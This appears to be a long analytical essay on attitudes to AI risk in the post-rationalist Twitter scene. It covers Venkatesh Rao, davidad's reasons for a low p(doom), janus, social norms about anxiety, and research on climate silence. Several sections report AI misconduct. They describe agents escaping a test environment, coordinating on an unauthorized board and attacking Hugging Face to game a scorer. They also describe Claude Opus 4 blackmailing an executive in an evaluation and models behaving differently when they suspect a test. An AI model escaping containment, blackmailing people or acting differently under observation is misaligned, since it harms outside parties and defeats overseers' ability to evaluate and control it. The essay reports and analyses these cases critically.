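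Deep Blue shows that a machine can beat the best human at something difficult without wanting to in any human sense. Rao would probably answer that chess and Go are closed worlds with fixed rules, whereas war and politics aren't. That is a reasonable objection, but it is a prediction that AI will do badly in open-ended situations. Events can count against that prediction, and it has no bearing on whether the word "superintelligence" has a meaning.

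### What the Hugging Face break-in showed

In July 2026 OpenAI announced that its agents had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts over a million AI models. *The AI That Hacked Its Way Out* (Klonick, 2026) reports that OpenAI blamed a combination of GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable, unreleased model. The agents were supposed to be solving hacking exercises, and they escaped by exploiting ordinary security weaknesses.

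METR, an organization that measures what AI systems can do, published an independent investigation in August. It found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorized message board, and that about 700 of them took part in the attack. Early accounts, including Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism*, said the motive was to steal the test answers. METR concluded that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to learn how the scoring worked.

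In *Walter Mitty Effects in AI Incident Analyses* (2026), Rao explains that the agents inferred from a research paper that the scorer would check how they obtained each answer and reject any reached by a shortcut. The scorer made no such check. Rao also describes an agent that recognized an attack on Hugging Face as unauthorized harm outside its assigned target. When another agent then posted "GO" with a deadline, the first took this as authorization and went ahead.

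Stories like this call for some caution. METR had too much material for people to read in the time available, so it relied heavily on AI agents to analyze it. METR warned that these analysts often uncritically adopted the perspective of the agents they were studying, which may have made the group look more impressive or better coordinated than it was.

Even so, the incident is hard to reconcile with much of Rao's 2022 essay. Nobody has shown that there is anything it is like to be one of these agents, yet hundreds of them worked together on something OpenAI hadn't asked for, harming a company that had no part in the test. Rao had allowed that an AI with a dreamlike picture of the world might be dangerous, but only in the way a psychotic stranger with a brick is. He was partly right, because the agents did act on a fantasy about the scorer, but his comparison doesn't account for the organized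 cooperation of about 700 agents.

Rao could reply that these agents had more experience of a world than GPT-3 did. The programmer and blogger Willison (2026) suspects that the incident happened while OpenAI was training the new model, because the company's account mentions a training run and a "reward signal". If he is right, the agents were learning by trial and error in a small world of their own, a bit like AlphaGo Zero. Rao would then have to rely on his claim that an AI with such experience poses only ordinary engineering risks.

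The incident lends more support to that claim. Heidy Khlaaf, a former OpenAI safety engineer, says in the AI Now Institute's *What Really Happened When OpenAI Bots Escaped a Cybersecurity Test* that very basic engineering practices could have prevented it. She thinks talk of autonomy and intent suits OpenAI because it makes the company's models look powerful and shifts the blame onto them. Haldar, in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Hack*, likewise calls the break-in more of a systems problem than an alignment problem.

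They are probably right that better security would have stopped these agents. But if a bank's cashiers empty an unlocked vault, the manager should ask why they did it as well as buy a lock. *OpenAI Offers Straight Laced Postmortem* similarly criticizes OpenAI for treating the problem as mostly prosaic.

The incident therefore supports one part of the case for AI risk, which is that software can cause goal-directed harm whether or not it experiences anything. Nor did the agents need to invent a goal of their own to cause harm. Rao argues that they clearly made their own plans, and to some extent organized themselves, but that nobody has shown they had an independent final goal. They were apparently still trying to do well on the test.

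Extinction would require much more. An AI would need a goal that gave it a reason to cause extinction, and the ability to defeat people all over the world who were trying to stop it. The July agents escaped from a badly isolated environment with reduced safeguards, and they put great effort into evading a check that didn't exist. A more capable group might be much harder to contain, but it might also have worked out that the scorer was simple and left Hugging Face alone. The events of July should considerably change the mind of anyone who doubted that AI agents would cooperate on harmful things nobody had asked for, but they are much weaker evidence that AI could overpower humanity.

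### Has Rao changed his mind?

Rao's tone has changed more than his position. His essay on the break-in takes its title from James Thurber's story about Walter Mitty, a daydreamer who passes a hospital and imagines himself a heroic surgeon. Rao thinks the agents were daydreaming in a similar way when they built an elaborate theory about the scorer from a few hints. He thinks commentators then theorized about the agents in the same way. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel described the rise and fall of "agent civilizations", and Zvi Mowshowitz saw events that rationalists had predicted.

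Rao's criticism of Zvi is a good one. Zvi treated the agents' mistake about the scorer as partly a sign of sophisticated reasoning, because a well-designed test should have worked the way they expected. If a theory gets credit whether the agents are right or wrong, no incident can count against it. Rationalists could answer this by saying in advance what behavior would surprise them.

But Rao also criticizes skeptics who blame bad security alone. He proposes fixing all of OpenAI's security mistakes, then giving a large group of agents a safe shared space and difficult separate tasks. If they organize themselves again, he writes, "bad security explained the escape but not the swarm." In 2022 he thought precautions against special AI dangers could be useful only by accident, like a spear for hunting dragons that also works on sharks. He now grants that the rationalists' theory may produce excellent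 safety policy even if parts of it are wrong, and that some of what the agents did deserves "serious updating". The essay appeared in the AI-assisted section of his newsletter, so small shifts in wording may not mean much.

Rao hasn't withdrawn his philosophical complaint. In the subtitle of "Commodity Intelligence", a May 2026 post, he blames the appeal of "general intelligence" on a "costly category error", which is close to what he said four years earlier. His posts about AI also don't suggest that he has become afraid of it. In December 2025, he responded to the idea that OpenAI is too big to fail by asking whether bigger models, like bigger stars, fail faster. In September 2026, he published "EA Safety", subtitled "EA promises to solve AI Safety. Now we have two problems." A later post likens AI panic to the anxiety that accompanied early capitalism.

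That September he also published "The Accelerationist Case for Frontier Pacing", subtitled "Slow AI is smooth AI, smooth AI is fast AI". Someone who wants AI to arrive quickly could support slower development if they think rushing causes accidents and delays. So Rao and a frightened rationalist could both ask OpenAI to slow down for a few months, even though he thinks the rationalist's reason makes no sense.

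## What does the scene's optimism about AI rest on?

Venkatesh Rao is calm about AI because he thinks the usual fear of it makes no sense. Some other people in and around TPOT think the fear does make sense but are hopeful anyway. Their hope has at least three sources: a habit of facing bad news cheerfully, a good impression of the language models they talk to, and a belief that very capable minds tend to become wise.

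Some people in the scene have an argument for their optimism, and others are cheerful but don't expect AI to go well. Outsiders could easily but unfairly describe them all as vibes-based optimists, people who expect AI to go well mainly because of temperament or an overall impression, not a stated argument.

### Cheerfulness as a habit

Visakan Veerasamy, a Singaporean writer who goes by Visa, has a large following in TPOT for his long, interlinked Twitter threads and for encouraging other people. On his home page, *Hi, I'm Visa!*, he says he wants to help build "the greatest social graph of friendly, ambitious nerds" the world has seen. One of his ebooks is about becoming kinder, bolder and more curious, and another is partly about persisting through despair. He recommends an older essay as a fair picture of how he handles "the widely-perceived crisis of existence".

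That essay, *one must imagine Sisyphus LOL-ing*, describes life as an absurd circus in which people amuse themselves with elaborate games even though death is inevitable. It starts from Albert Camus's essay about Sisyphus, whom the gods condemned to push a boulder up a hill forever. Camus concluded that we must imagine Sisyphus happy, and Veerasamy changed "happy" to "LOL-ing" for the title.

Veerasamy wasn't writing about AI and has no well-known p(doom), so although he is a good example of the habit, he shouldn't be counted among the people who think AI is safe. The death he laughs at is certain, so his attitude doesn't depend on good odds, and someone with a p(doom) of 90% could adopt it as easily as someone with a p(doom) of 1%.

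Other people do apply this attitude to AI. In *optimism agency*, shahidhn writes that doomers are wrong "not necessarily in their predictions" but in their posture, and calls optimism an "agency-growing virtue". The writer has no obvious connection to TPOT, but the idea would fit in there. The idea is also plausible, because people who are sure they will fail often don't try.

The risk is that people start to treat a useful attitude as a forecast. A woman who starts a restaurant will probably work harder if she tells herself it will succeed. But when her parents offer to mortgage their house to pay for the kitchen, she should remember how many restaurants close. Similarly, cheerfulness may help someone get through a week of work on AI safety, but it shouldn't affect how strict they think the safety rules ought to be.

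In *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?* (2024), the physicist Michael Nielsen calls himself an optimist in the sense that he is looking for a way to get the benefits of science safely, which isn't the same as expecting the world to find one. He writes that he grew so worried about AI that he considered becoming an anti-AI activist. He thinks that if science continues under today's institutions, people will probably discover "recipes for ruin", cheap and simple ways for a small group to do catastrophic damage, and that superintelligence would greatly speed up their discovery.

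### Getting to know the models

The writer janus, who posts on Twitter as repligate, has spent years in long, exploratory conversations with language models to find out what they are like. janus has written with great admiration about the character of Claude 3 Opus, which Anthropic released in 2024.

But janus's optimism is qualified. In the essay "Simulators" (2022), janus argued that a model such as GPT-3 is more like a simulator that can produce many characters than like a person. It can continue a text in the voice of a physicist, a liar or a helpful assistant, and these characters can have goals that the model as a whole lacks. So meeting a kind character shows that the model can produce one, but not what else it can produce.

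janus has also worried about what companies do to their models. "Mysteries of mode collapse" (2022) describes an OpenAI model that gave nearly the same answer every time, even to questions with many reasonable answers, apparently because of how OpenAI had trained it to follow instructions. More recently janus has objected to the retirement of older Claude models. In "Cyborgism" (2023), Nicholas Kees and janus proposed that alignment researchers use language models to extend their own thinking, and not hand the research over to autonomous agents. It would be odd to prefer this if you thought the agents were sure to be trustworthy.

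Alongside affection for one model, janus has serious doubts about how companies train and use models in general. A reader who sees only the affectionate posts could easily misjudge how safe janus thinks AI is.

### Why davidad's p(doom) fell below 5%

David Dalrymple, usually called davidad, ran the Safeguarded AI programme at ARIA, a British government research agency, until earlier this year. In July 2026 he told Nathan Labenz, in the Cognitive Revolution interview *Alignment with Awakening*, that his p(doom) had fallen from "in the 70s" in 2022 to less than 5%. His Buddhist vocabulary fits post-rationalism, but he doesn't claim to belong to TPOT, so it is safer to call him adjacent to it.

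Dalrymple first read about superhuman machines at eight, in a book by the futurist Ray Kurzweil, and for years he assumed they would be wise as well as clever. AlphaGo Zero changed his mind, because it taught itself to play better than the original AlphaGo, which had learned from human games. He took this to mean that an AI could become extremely capable without picking up anything human, including human values.

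He then spent some time at Oxford looking for a way to train AI toward wisdom but didn't find one, so he turned to containment. He proposed treating unsafe AI "kind of like uranium", which people keep inside an engineered vessel while they extract something useful from it. The AI might design a mask, for example, along with a proof that the design meets a detailed specification.

Meanwhile, he kept testing each new language model to see whether it was becoming wise. He thought the answer was basically no from GPT-2 to OpenAI's o3, which he calls "a pathological liar". In 2025, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4 began to give him answers he respected. Gemini helped him make progress on the philosophical questions he had abandoned at Oxford. He thinks most later models have continued in the same direction.

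These conversations changed his mind, but he also has a theory of why the models improved. It has three parts:

- **Moral truth.** Dalrymple is a moral realist, which means he thinks some claims about what is good are true regardless of who believes them. He compares this to mathematics, where people in ancient Babylon and China found the same quadratic equation. Groups that cooperate tend to outcompete groups that don't, so he thinks cultures have gradually discovered real facts about how to live. A sufficiently intelligent AI should discover them too.
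- **Linked traits.** When researchers trained a model to write insecure computer code, it also started praising Hitler. Dalrymple infers that models represent good and evil as opposite ends of one scale, so training a model in any virtue should make it better all round. Human writing gives it a slightly good start. Rewarding it only for passing tests pulls it the other way, because cheating is one way to pass.
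- **The market.** He thinks companies will correct training that makes a model deceptive, because customers won't buy a misaligned product.

Dalrymple would like companies to go further and aim for an AI like a bodhisattva, a figure in Buddhism devoted to the good of all beings. Such an AI would gladly serve people but refuse to let them use it for harm. Like Emmett Shear, who favors organic alignment, Dalrymple doesn't want an AI that simply obeys.

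Despite his low p(doom), Dalrymple says that if humanity were better at coordinating, it would make sense to pause for about 12 years to reduce the risk to about 2%. He has given up on a pause mainly because he thinks the American and Chinese governments and the AI companies would not now see it as in their interest.

That sets him apart from effective accelerationism, or e/acc, a movement that wants AI developed as fast as possible. According to The New Atlantis' *Tech Strikes Back*, its pseudonymous founder Beff Jezos announced it on Twitter in May 2022, and it regards the field of AI safety and effective altruism as adversaries. Its founders say they support work on alignment but don't want fear to guide technology. E/acc is a position on how fast to develop AI, so someone can laugh like Veerasamy, admire a model like janus or believe in wise machines like Dalrymple and still want everyone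 to slow down.

### What he still fears

Dalrymple divides his remaining 5% into five dangers and gives each of them about one percentage point:

1. He is wrong that capable minds tend toward wisdom.
2. Solar farms that power AI compete with agriculture for land, and people can no longer get enough food.
3. Someone uses AI to create an exceptionally deadly disease.
4. A country attacks because it believes its military AI gives it a decisive advantage, and the enemy turns out to have something just as good.
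5. Two powerful coalitions of AIs get most things right but are also violent, and they go to war with each other.

He puts another 20 or 30% on a future in which power becomes concentrated in a somewhat dystopian but not catastrophic way. He considers it "100% inevitable" that biological humans will eventually have no power, even collectively. He doesn't think this has to be bad, since people don't need to run the universe to live well, and he hopes to upload his own mind.

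Dalrymple's low p(doom) therefore depends heavily on what he counts as doom. Someone who considers a permanent loss of human control an existential catastrophe could agree with all his predictions and still report a p(doom) close to 100%. Dalrymple would reply that in a hundred years we will look at our AI successors and "see ourselves fully realized". This disagreement is about values, so new information about the models would not settle it.

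The first item on his list also requires him to be almost certain of his theory. If being wrong about wisdom would mean a 50% chance of doom, he has to be 98% sure he is right for this item to add only one percentage point. Someone who finds the theory fairly convincing but gives it a 30% chance of being wrong would get 15 points from this item, and a total of about 19% if the other four dangers stay the same.

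### Would a wise AI have to be kind?

Being 98% sure seems far too confident to me or to anyone who has watched philosophers argue about moral realism for two thousand years.

 Dalrymple says moral realism is also his main disagreement with Yudkowsky, who thinks an AI's goals could be almost anything, however intelligent it is.

Even if moral realism is true, an AI that knew what was good might not care. A con man can understand that it is wrong to rob a widow, and knowing this may even help him gain her trust. Dalrymple's argument requires wisdom to include the motivation to do good, but the comparison with mathematics supports only the idea that different minds could discover the same facts.

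His point about cooperation has a similar gap. Cooperation is useful when the others have something to offer or can retaliate. Humans became dominant by cooperating with one another, and they now keep billions of chickens and pigs in conditions that Dalrymple himself calls atrocious. An AI could likewise learn to cooperate well with other AIs while treating people as badly as humans treat these animals.

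The research on insecure code is better evidence, because it shows that training a model on one narrow task can change how it behaves elsewhere. But it is also a reason to worry: if a little bad training can spoil a model's character, a company could do this by accident. Dalrymple thinks this is roughly what happened with o3.

The market is a weak safeguard. Labenz pointed out that people may not want a completely honest agent to negotiate for them, since it might admit that they have no other offers. Dalrymple answered that AI agents will be so productive that they won't need to deceive anyone. That may be true, but customers will often want an agent that is both productive and good at bluffing if they can get one. The recommender systems that David Chapman blames for social collapse have also been extremely successful commercially.

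Dalrymple accepts that some AIs will go bad, and he expects the good ones to form a coalition against them. If 20 AIs work together and each has a one in 1,000 chance of defecting on a given day, he says, a majority will never defect. This is right if they defect independently, because the chance that at least 11 do so on the same day is less than one in a trillion trillion. But if they share a flaw that makes them all defect together, the chance of a majority defecting is still one in 1,000 each day, or about 31% over a year.

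Dalrymple wants to reduce this problem by using different models and different instructions. He thinks different instructions alone are probably enough, but that now looks doubtful because a majority of the OpenAI agents in the Hugging Face incident joined the attack.

### When is an impression evidence?

Dalrymple says some empirical evidence supports his view, though it is "not as significant as my non empirical vibes". He calls his experience of the models "radically empirical", meaning that it convinced him but he can't pass it on. He tells listeners not to change their minds just because he sounds sure. Labenz thought this sounded a lot like janus.

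An impression can be good evidence even when nobody can explain it. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman documented how intuition goes wrong, while Gary Klein studied firefighters whose intuition saved lives. In "Conditions for Intuitive Expertise" (2009), they agreed that people can trust a skilled intuition if the environment is regular enough to contain reliable cues and they have learned those cues through long practice with good feedback. Experienced nurses can sometimes tell that a premature baby has an infection before a blood test detects it. Stock pickers feel just as confident, but prices are too unpredictable for them to learn much. Kahneman and Klein therefore thought that confidence alone was a poor guide to whether an intuition was right.

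A chatbot is a fairly regular environment in some ways. A user can ask the same model the same question a hundred times, and thousands of hours of this could teach them a lot about its habits. The feedback is also good on things the user can check, such as whether the model's code runs or which requests it refuses.

Judging a model's character is much harder. People most want to know how it would behave if it had real power and nobody could stop it. Unlike the nurse, who gets her blood test back the next day, they can't find out from a conversation about the meaning of life whether they guessed right. Someone could have 5,000 such conversations, become more confident after each one and never learn that they were mistaken.

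Nielsen suspects that intuitions about existential risk come from people's training. He writes that physicists and chemists have a feeling for how much power is hidden in matter, while many economists don't. He concludes that it is reasonable to demand a detailed argument for a claimed threat, "not intuition from a subculture". A claim that the threat has gone away should also require a detailed argument.

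Long acquaintance with a model still has an advantage over short tests. A standard test might consist of 500 questions with each answer graded separately, so it can miss a habit that appears only after 40 messages or when someone asks the same thing in ten different moods. janus noticed the repetitive answers by playing with the model. janus first attributed them to training on human ratings, but later learned that OpenAI hadn't trained that model this way. Kahneman and Klein would predict roughly this mistake, because janus had plenty of feedback on how the model behaved and very little on why.

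### A model that wants you to like it

Companies train chatbots partly on people's ratings of their answers. People like agreement and praise, so the training can reward flattery. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o within days because it made the model far too flattering. Dalrymple himself dislikes training models on the judgment of someone who spends a few seconds choosing between two answers.

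This is a problem for the experiment he recommends. For about $50, he says, anyone can talk to a model without its usual instructions, ask what it would like its instructions to be, and show persistent, friendly curiosity for a dozen messages. Then they can mention that Dalrymple thinks it is good at philosophy and ask about the meaning of life. A wise model might well give a profound answer, but so might a model that was merely good at pleasing people, because it would have had a dozen messages to learn what this person hoped to hear.

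The best statement of this problem is in an introduction to the episode that Labenz had Claude Fable 5 write. We would expect the model to agree with Dalrymple if it had grasped something true about goodness, but we would expect the same if it very accurately mirrored what wise-sounding humans approve of. Both theories predict the agreement equally well, so it can't help us choose between them.

Dalrymple also cites an experiment by Cameron Berg, who asked models whether there is anything it is like to be them and then told them, "do not hedge". Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 usually switched from uncertainty to a clear yes, while 4.7 and 4.8 stayed uncertain. Dalrymple thinks the later models are worse because training has taught them to doubt their own experience. But "do not hedge" is an instruction to give a definite answer, so the earlier models may just be more obedient.

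A better version of Dalrymple's experiment would compare people with opposite expectations. Twenty people who expect wisdom and twenty who expect a schemer could each talk to the same model for an hour. Strangers could then rate the model's replies without knowing which group they came from. If the model seemed equally wise in both groups, the wisdom would not be a reflection of the person asking, though it could still be a performance that the model gives everyone.

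### Behaving for the examiner

Models can also behave differently when they detect a test. In an experiment Anthropic published in 2025, Claude Opus 4 handled email for a fictional company and discovered that an executive planned to replace it and was having an affair. The researchers asked the model to consider whether the situation was a test. It blackmailed the executive in 55.1% of the runs in which it concluded that the situation was real, and in 6.5% of those in which it concluded that it was being tested.

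Opus 4 is one of the two models whose answers changed Dalrymple's mind. The experiment doesn't prove that those answers were insincere. The researchers had built an artificial situation with few good options, and they sorted the runs by what the model wrote, which may not match what caused its behavior. But someone could have had a wonderful conversation with Opus 4 about the good life without suspecting that it would do this.

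Recognizing a test can also make a model behave worse. Labenz asked why Claude is ruthless in Andon Labs' business simulations while OpenAI's models follow the rules. Dalrymple attributes this to Anthropic telling Claude, during some of its training, that it is in a test and that breaking the rules there is helpful. He suspects that Claude has learned to treat tests as games. So a model might behave better than usual in one test and worse in another, and the person watching has to know how the model interprets the situation.

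A long, friendly chat doesn't solve this problem. Dalrymple says capable models are guarded at first because they can't tell whether they are talking to an alignment researcher trying to catch them out, and he advises people to earn their trust. He may be right, but a conversation with a less guarded model still doesn't show how it would act if it controlled a power grid. In *Technological Optimism and Appropriate Fear* (2025), Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark calls models' situational awareness a symptom of something "fiendishly complex" inside the system that we can't fully explain or predict. He finds this scary whether or not the models are conscious.

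### The next model is a stranger

A friend of 20 years will usually still be reliable next year, but a company can replace a chatbot overnight with a differently trained model of the same name. Dalrymple's own account describes models getting both better and worse: o3 lied constantly, Opus 4 seemed to be getting wise, Opus 4.7 and 4.8 were "steps in the wrong direction", and Fable 5 was "back on track". If two releases in a row can get worse, a good impression of Fable 5 is fairly weak evidence about the models companies will build in 2028, which will probably also be much more powerful.

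Dalrymple expects companies to keep correcting their mistakes. They might, as long as the mistakes are embarrassing and customers can switch to another product. That expectation is much less reassuring for a model whose first serious mistake could be irreversible.

People who know the models well could test how accurate their intuition is and get feedback that they can't get from conversation. Before a company publishes its safety tests of a new model, they could talk to the model for a week and write down how often they expect it to cheat, lie or blackmail someone. People who had never spoken to it could make the same predictions from earlier models' results. If janus and Dalrymple consistently did better, the rest of us should take their impressions much more seriously, at least about the kinds of behavior the tests measure.

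## Do norms about anxiety and earnestness decide which views on AI spread?

If TPOT made worried members uncomfortable, they might keep quiet, and the scene's tweets could look relaxed about AI even though many members were afraid. Several members have described norms that might have this effect. But nobody seems to have compared members' private views on AI with what they post, so the evidence that norms decide which views spread is indirect.

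### Is it bad manners to be anxious?

Jacob Falkovich's list of the scene's customs in *Explaining the Twitter Postrat Scene* doesn't mention anxiety, so someone who politely says that AI terrifies them hasn't broken any rule on it. Members look down on pontificating about the issue of the day and encourage one another to flirt, play silly games and make friends. The only rule they strongly enforce is to be cordial in replies, and they block people who break it.

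Falkovich describes a challenge that self-described postrats put to rationalists: "if you're so smart, why aren't you happy?" Many prominent postrats had tried LessWrong's approach to self-improvement and found that it made their personal struggles worse. They now often tweet about trauma, therapy, meditation and "just vibing". One commenter asked whether postrats are actually happy, and another replied that they don't have to be, since they don't claim to be smarter than anyone. A postrat who worries about AI and hears this challenge often enough might conclude that their worry is embarrassing. But the challenge is worthless as an argument about AI, because being unhappy about a danger doesn't show that someone is wrong about it.

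Qiaochu Yuan, who had called the rationalists an unhealthy cult in a widely shared thread, tweeted in January 2021 that a postrationalist is really someone "recovering from the totalizing memes in the rationalist ecosystem". A totalizing idea takes over a person's whole life, as AI doom can if time spent on anything else feels stolen from saving the world. Yuan added that recovery is especially hard because you can't refute these ideas just by saying that AGI is impossible.

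So Yuan was objecting to the idea's effect on people, and more or less admitted having no easy answer to the idea itself. If many members came to TPOT to recover, their friends could avoid bringing up AI out of kindness, much as they wouldn't order wine for someone who has just stopped drinking.

In the unfinished draft *Why I'm Not A Postrat*, an anonymous critic reproduces the tweet and thinks this kindness is a mistake. To the critic, calling dread "trauma" suggests that the cure is to feel as you did before, and the critic asks why bad news shouldn't change how a person behaves. During the 2008 housing crash, the critic watched adults refuse to acknowledge problems that were hurting them and those around them, and vowed never to live that way. The critic also thinks that a postrat who follows the scene's ideas to their conclusion should be as gloomy as anyone who fears extinction.

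### Earnest about life, wary of campaigns

The scene doesn't discourage earnestness in general. Burton reports in The New Atlantis that Vogel tweets in-jokes, "deeply earnest meditations on the nature of spiritual reality", and posts that could be either, such as one that recommends getting over the fear of missing out by contemplating the love stories of our rodent-like ancestors. It would also be hard to talk for long about embodiment, healing or spiritual practices without being earnest, and Rosenstock (2023), who visited a gathering called Jesscamp, writes that many people in TPOT talk about these subjects.

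*Shitposting Hangover*, an essay by someone who calls their corner of the site "My Part of Twitter", describes a long conflict between earnestness and illegibility, the habit of writing so that only people who share the context understand. The writer wants a place where people "can earnestly discuss their dreams, ambitions, and passions". In *Rediscovering Irony*, Venkatesh Rao complains that the wider culture is too earnest. He writes that people have "uncritically valorized" sincerity since at least 2008 and treated irony unfairly.

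Accounts of Vibecamp, the scene's summer camp, give a similar impression. The host of Becoming Creature's *#26 Brooke Bowman talks Vibecamp* credits Bowman's "positivity" with turning an idea for a meetup into a huge party that lasted several days, but this is praise for one organizer, and attendees don't have to be positive. *why vibecamp* describes the network as "diverse in viewpoints but united around common norms of behaviour". Shen's *157*, a newsletter about the camp's second year, lists "AI enthusiast/doomer" alongside identities such as gamer, cosplayer and furry, so apparently a person could be known as a doomer there and still be welcome.

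Members probably welcome solemn campaigning about AI less than personal accounts of fear. Someone who writes "I lay awake last night thinking about AI and my daughter" is doing what other members do when they write about a divorce. But answering a joke with a petition to pause AI is pontificating about the news, may sound partisan, and asks people who enjoy having no shared mission to adopt one. This distinction fits what members say about themselves, but none of them was writing about AI, so how they would treat the petitioner is a guess.

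Rationalist norms also distort what people say. *The Seeker's Game*, a set of vignettes based on interviews in the San Francisco Bay Area, describes Adrian, who thinks in parables and anecdotes. He edits his LessWrong posts heavily, adding citations and tidy arguments, because he expects readers to dismiss him otherwise. In *Consider chilling out in 2028*, Valentine says people push away attempts to talk about the emotional side of doom because such talk makes the real danger seem less dire. If he is right, sounding calm on LessWrong may be as awkward as sounding frightened in TPOT. Someone who starts joking about AI after moving from LessWrong to TPOT may be adapting to the new audience and still hold the same views.

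### From 40 worried members to 2% of what people see

Norms could make worry less visible in four ways. Worried people might leave, or stay and say less about AI. They might post as often as everyone else but get less attention than people who are calm or funny. Or they might express their worry as a joke or as acceptance, so that readers don't recognize it.

Suppose 40 of a scene's 100 members are worried about AI. The other 60 each post about it once a week, and the worried members post a fifth as often. The worried members then write 8 of every 68 posts, or about 12%. A newcomer who judged opinion by the share of posts would think 12% of members were worried instead of 40%, even though nobody had lied or changed their mind.

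The table adds the other three effects one at a time. All the numbers are invented.

| What happens | Share of what people see that looks worried |
|---|---|
| Everyone posts equally often | 40 of 100 (40%) |
| Worried members post a fifth as often | 8 of 68 (12%) |
| Ten of the 40 worried members also leave | 6 of 66 (9%) |
| Each post by a calm member also gets twice as many views | 6 of 126 (5%) |
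| Half the worried posts are also jokes that readers take for calm | 3 of 126 (2%) |

In this example, ten worried people leaving lowers the worried side's share by three percentage points, while worried members posting less lowers it by 28. These figures depend a little on which change is counted first, but a scene could lose a quarter of its worried members and still look fairly worried if the rest spoke freely.

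The effects can also reinforce one another. A worried member who sees that only 12% of posts share their fear may decide that they are nearly alone and post even less. Differences in how often people post could also make a scene look more frightened than it is. If worried members posted twice as often as the rest, as people with a cause often do, they would write 80 of 140 posts, or 57%.

### Which of the four actually happens?

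There is some evidence that people in TPOT leave or go quiet, but for reasons other than AI. *Shitposting Hangover* says that many members were asking why they should keep posting, and that some were switching to longer writing while others were leaving. They were tired of low-effort jokes and of everyone discussing the same topic. The writer thinks dissatisfied members had little reason to complain in public, and says that "very different discussions happen on alts & in DMs" (second accounts and private messages). The essay doesn't report that anyone hid a fear of extinction, but people who hide their boredom from the rest of the scene could hide that fear too.

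The case for the third effect, that funny posts get more attention, is stronger. Falkovich guessed that his QAnon tweet reached a hundred times as many people as an essay would have, and he hopes that more than 1% of them stopped to ask what it meant. If exactly 1% did, they would only equal the number of people who would have read the essay. A commenter called 1% unbelievable, since they barely reflect on 1% of the LessWrong comments they read, and expected a handful of people at best. A joke about AI doom could therefore reach many people, with few of them realizing that its author is afraid.

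The fourth effect would work the same way. Falkovich defends shitposting as a way to express a real opinion without committing to a position that others can attack. This gives a worried member a comfortable way to mention AI. They can post that they have stopped flossing because of the singularity, and readers have to guess how serious they are.

Acceptance can be just as hard to interpret. Matthew Gray sits on the board of Lightcone Infrastructure, a nonprofit that supports people who work on existential risk, so he is closer to the rationalists than to TPOT. He told Ozy that he has three terminal conditions: aging, multiple sclerosis and AI. He isn't very worried about his multiple sclerosis getting worse because he is "pretty sure the robots will kill me first". This is a much gloomier forecast than most anxious people would give, but someone who saw only that line on Twitter might take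 it for a joke at the doomers' expense.

### What climate change can teach us about silence

Researchers have studied silence about climate change for much longer than silence about AI. The sociologist Kari Norgaard spent the unusually warm winter of 2000–2001 in a rural Norwegian community, observing daily life and conducting 46 interviews. The snow came two months late, nobody could fish on the ice, and the newspapers blamed global warming. In her book *Living in Denial* (2011), she reports that residents knew about global warming and found it disturbing, but rarely discussed it or put pressure on politicians. The subject made them feel helpless and guilty, and local norms favored staying optimistic and in control. Teachers, for example, felt they shouldn't be too gloomy in front of their students.

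This is probably the closest parallel to what might happen in TPOT, because people can enforce a norm like this by changing the subject, without disputing the facts. But Norgaard studied only one community and had to infer why people kept quiet. Someone may not discuss global warming in the grocery store because they are busy shopping, rather than because a norm discourages it.

Silence about climate change is also common elsewhere. *Naming, challenging and breaking the climate silence* (Marshall, 2016) cites research by Yale and George Mason universities in which three-quarters of Americans said they rarely or never discussed global warming with family or friends. That doesn't show they were suppressing anything, since most people also rarely discuss subjects such as pensions and dentistry.

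One possible reason is "pluralistic ignorance", when most people in a group hold a view but wrongly think that the others don't. In *Climate of silence*, Geiger and Swim (2016) tested in two studies whether this keeps people who are concerned about the climate from talking about it. In the first, people who knew that others shared their concern were more willing to discuss it than people who misjudged what others thought. In the second, the researchers corrected the mistake, and concerned participants became more willing to talk. According to Michigan Public (2016), the researchers studied how 305 Penn State students might discuss the subject with their peers.

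*Climate of silence* (2016) reports that students who thought others disagreed with them stayed quiet because they expected to seem less competent, not because they expected to be disliked. TPOT is friendly, so a member worried about AI might not fear losing friends there. They might still fear looking like someone who missed the joke, or who believes something that cleverer people gave up years ago, and friendly replies wouldn't do much to ease that fear.

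Silence then misleads others about what people believe. Nathaniel Geiger told Munoz that when most people don't voice an opinion, others believe nobody holds it, which keeps a "spiral of silence" going. Sandra Geiger, who wrote a newer study, said in the Association for Psychological Science's *Pro-Climate Sentiments Are More Common Than You Think* that people need to speak up to break the spiral.

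Her own results suggest that this is harder than it sounds. In 2025, she and her colleagues found that people in all 11 countries they surveyed underestimated how many others held pro-climate views. Telling them the true figure made almost no difference, except perhaps for a slight increase in their willingness to speak. The 2016 result may depend on the participants being American students, or on what the researchers asked. Either way, a poll of TPOT's private fears probably wouldn't lead people to post about them much more.

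The largest trial provides some evidence that gloomy messages can spread. *Addressing climate change with behavioral science* (Vlasceanu, Doell and colleagues, 2024) tested 11 messages and exercises proposed by experts. The data came from 63 countries between July 2022 and July 2023, and *The International Climate Psychology Collaboration*, which describes the data, counts 59,508 eligible participants. One message, which used frightening climate information to provoke negative emotions, increased people's willingness to share climate information by about 12%, more than any other approach. However, it also made people do less of a tedious number-spotting task that funded real tree planting, and none of the 11 approaches increased the number of trees planted.

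So fear can help a message spread even when it doesn't help people act. If the same is true of AI, frightening posts should do well on Twitter, and the scene's taste for calm would have to overcome that advantage. The finding may not carry over, though, because participants only said they would share the information, and they were answering a survey rather than trying to impress friends who prize wit. Most people also accept that climate change is happening, whereas many people in TPOT sincerely believe that AI won't cause extinction.

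### The most earnest post of the year

Jacob Coxon announced his resignation from Anthropic on September 8, 2026, in seven posts on X with no jokes. The 27-year-old researcher accused Anthropic and OpenAI, where he had also worked, of "gambling with our lives", and said that the people building AI earnestly believe it could kill us all by the end of the decade. The posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, according to Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026), and had 169 million views by September 13, according to paddo's *I Agree With Jacob* (2026).

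It is hard to maintain after this that Twitter buries earnest warnings about AI. But other people had posted similar warnings there and reached far fewer readers. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, compares three resignations:

| Who resigned | When | Approximate views |
|---|---|---|
| Jan Leike, from OpenAI | May 2024 | 6.1 million |
| Mrinank Sharma, from Anthropic | February 2026 | 1 million, in two days |
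| Jacob Coxon, from Anthropic | September 2026 | Over 100 million, within days |

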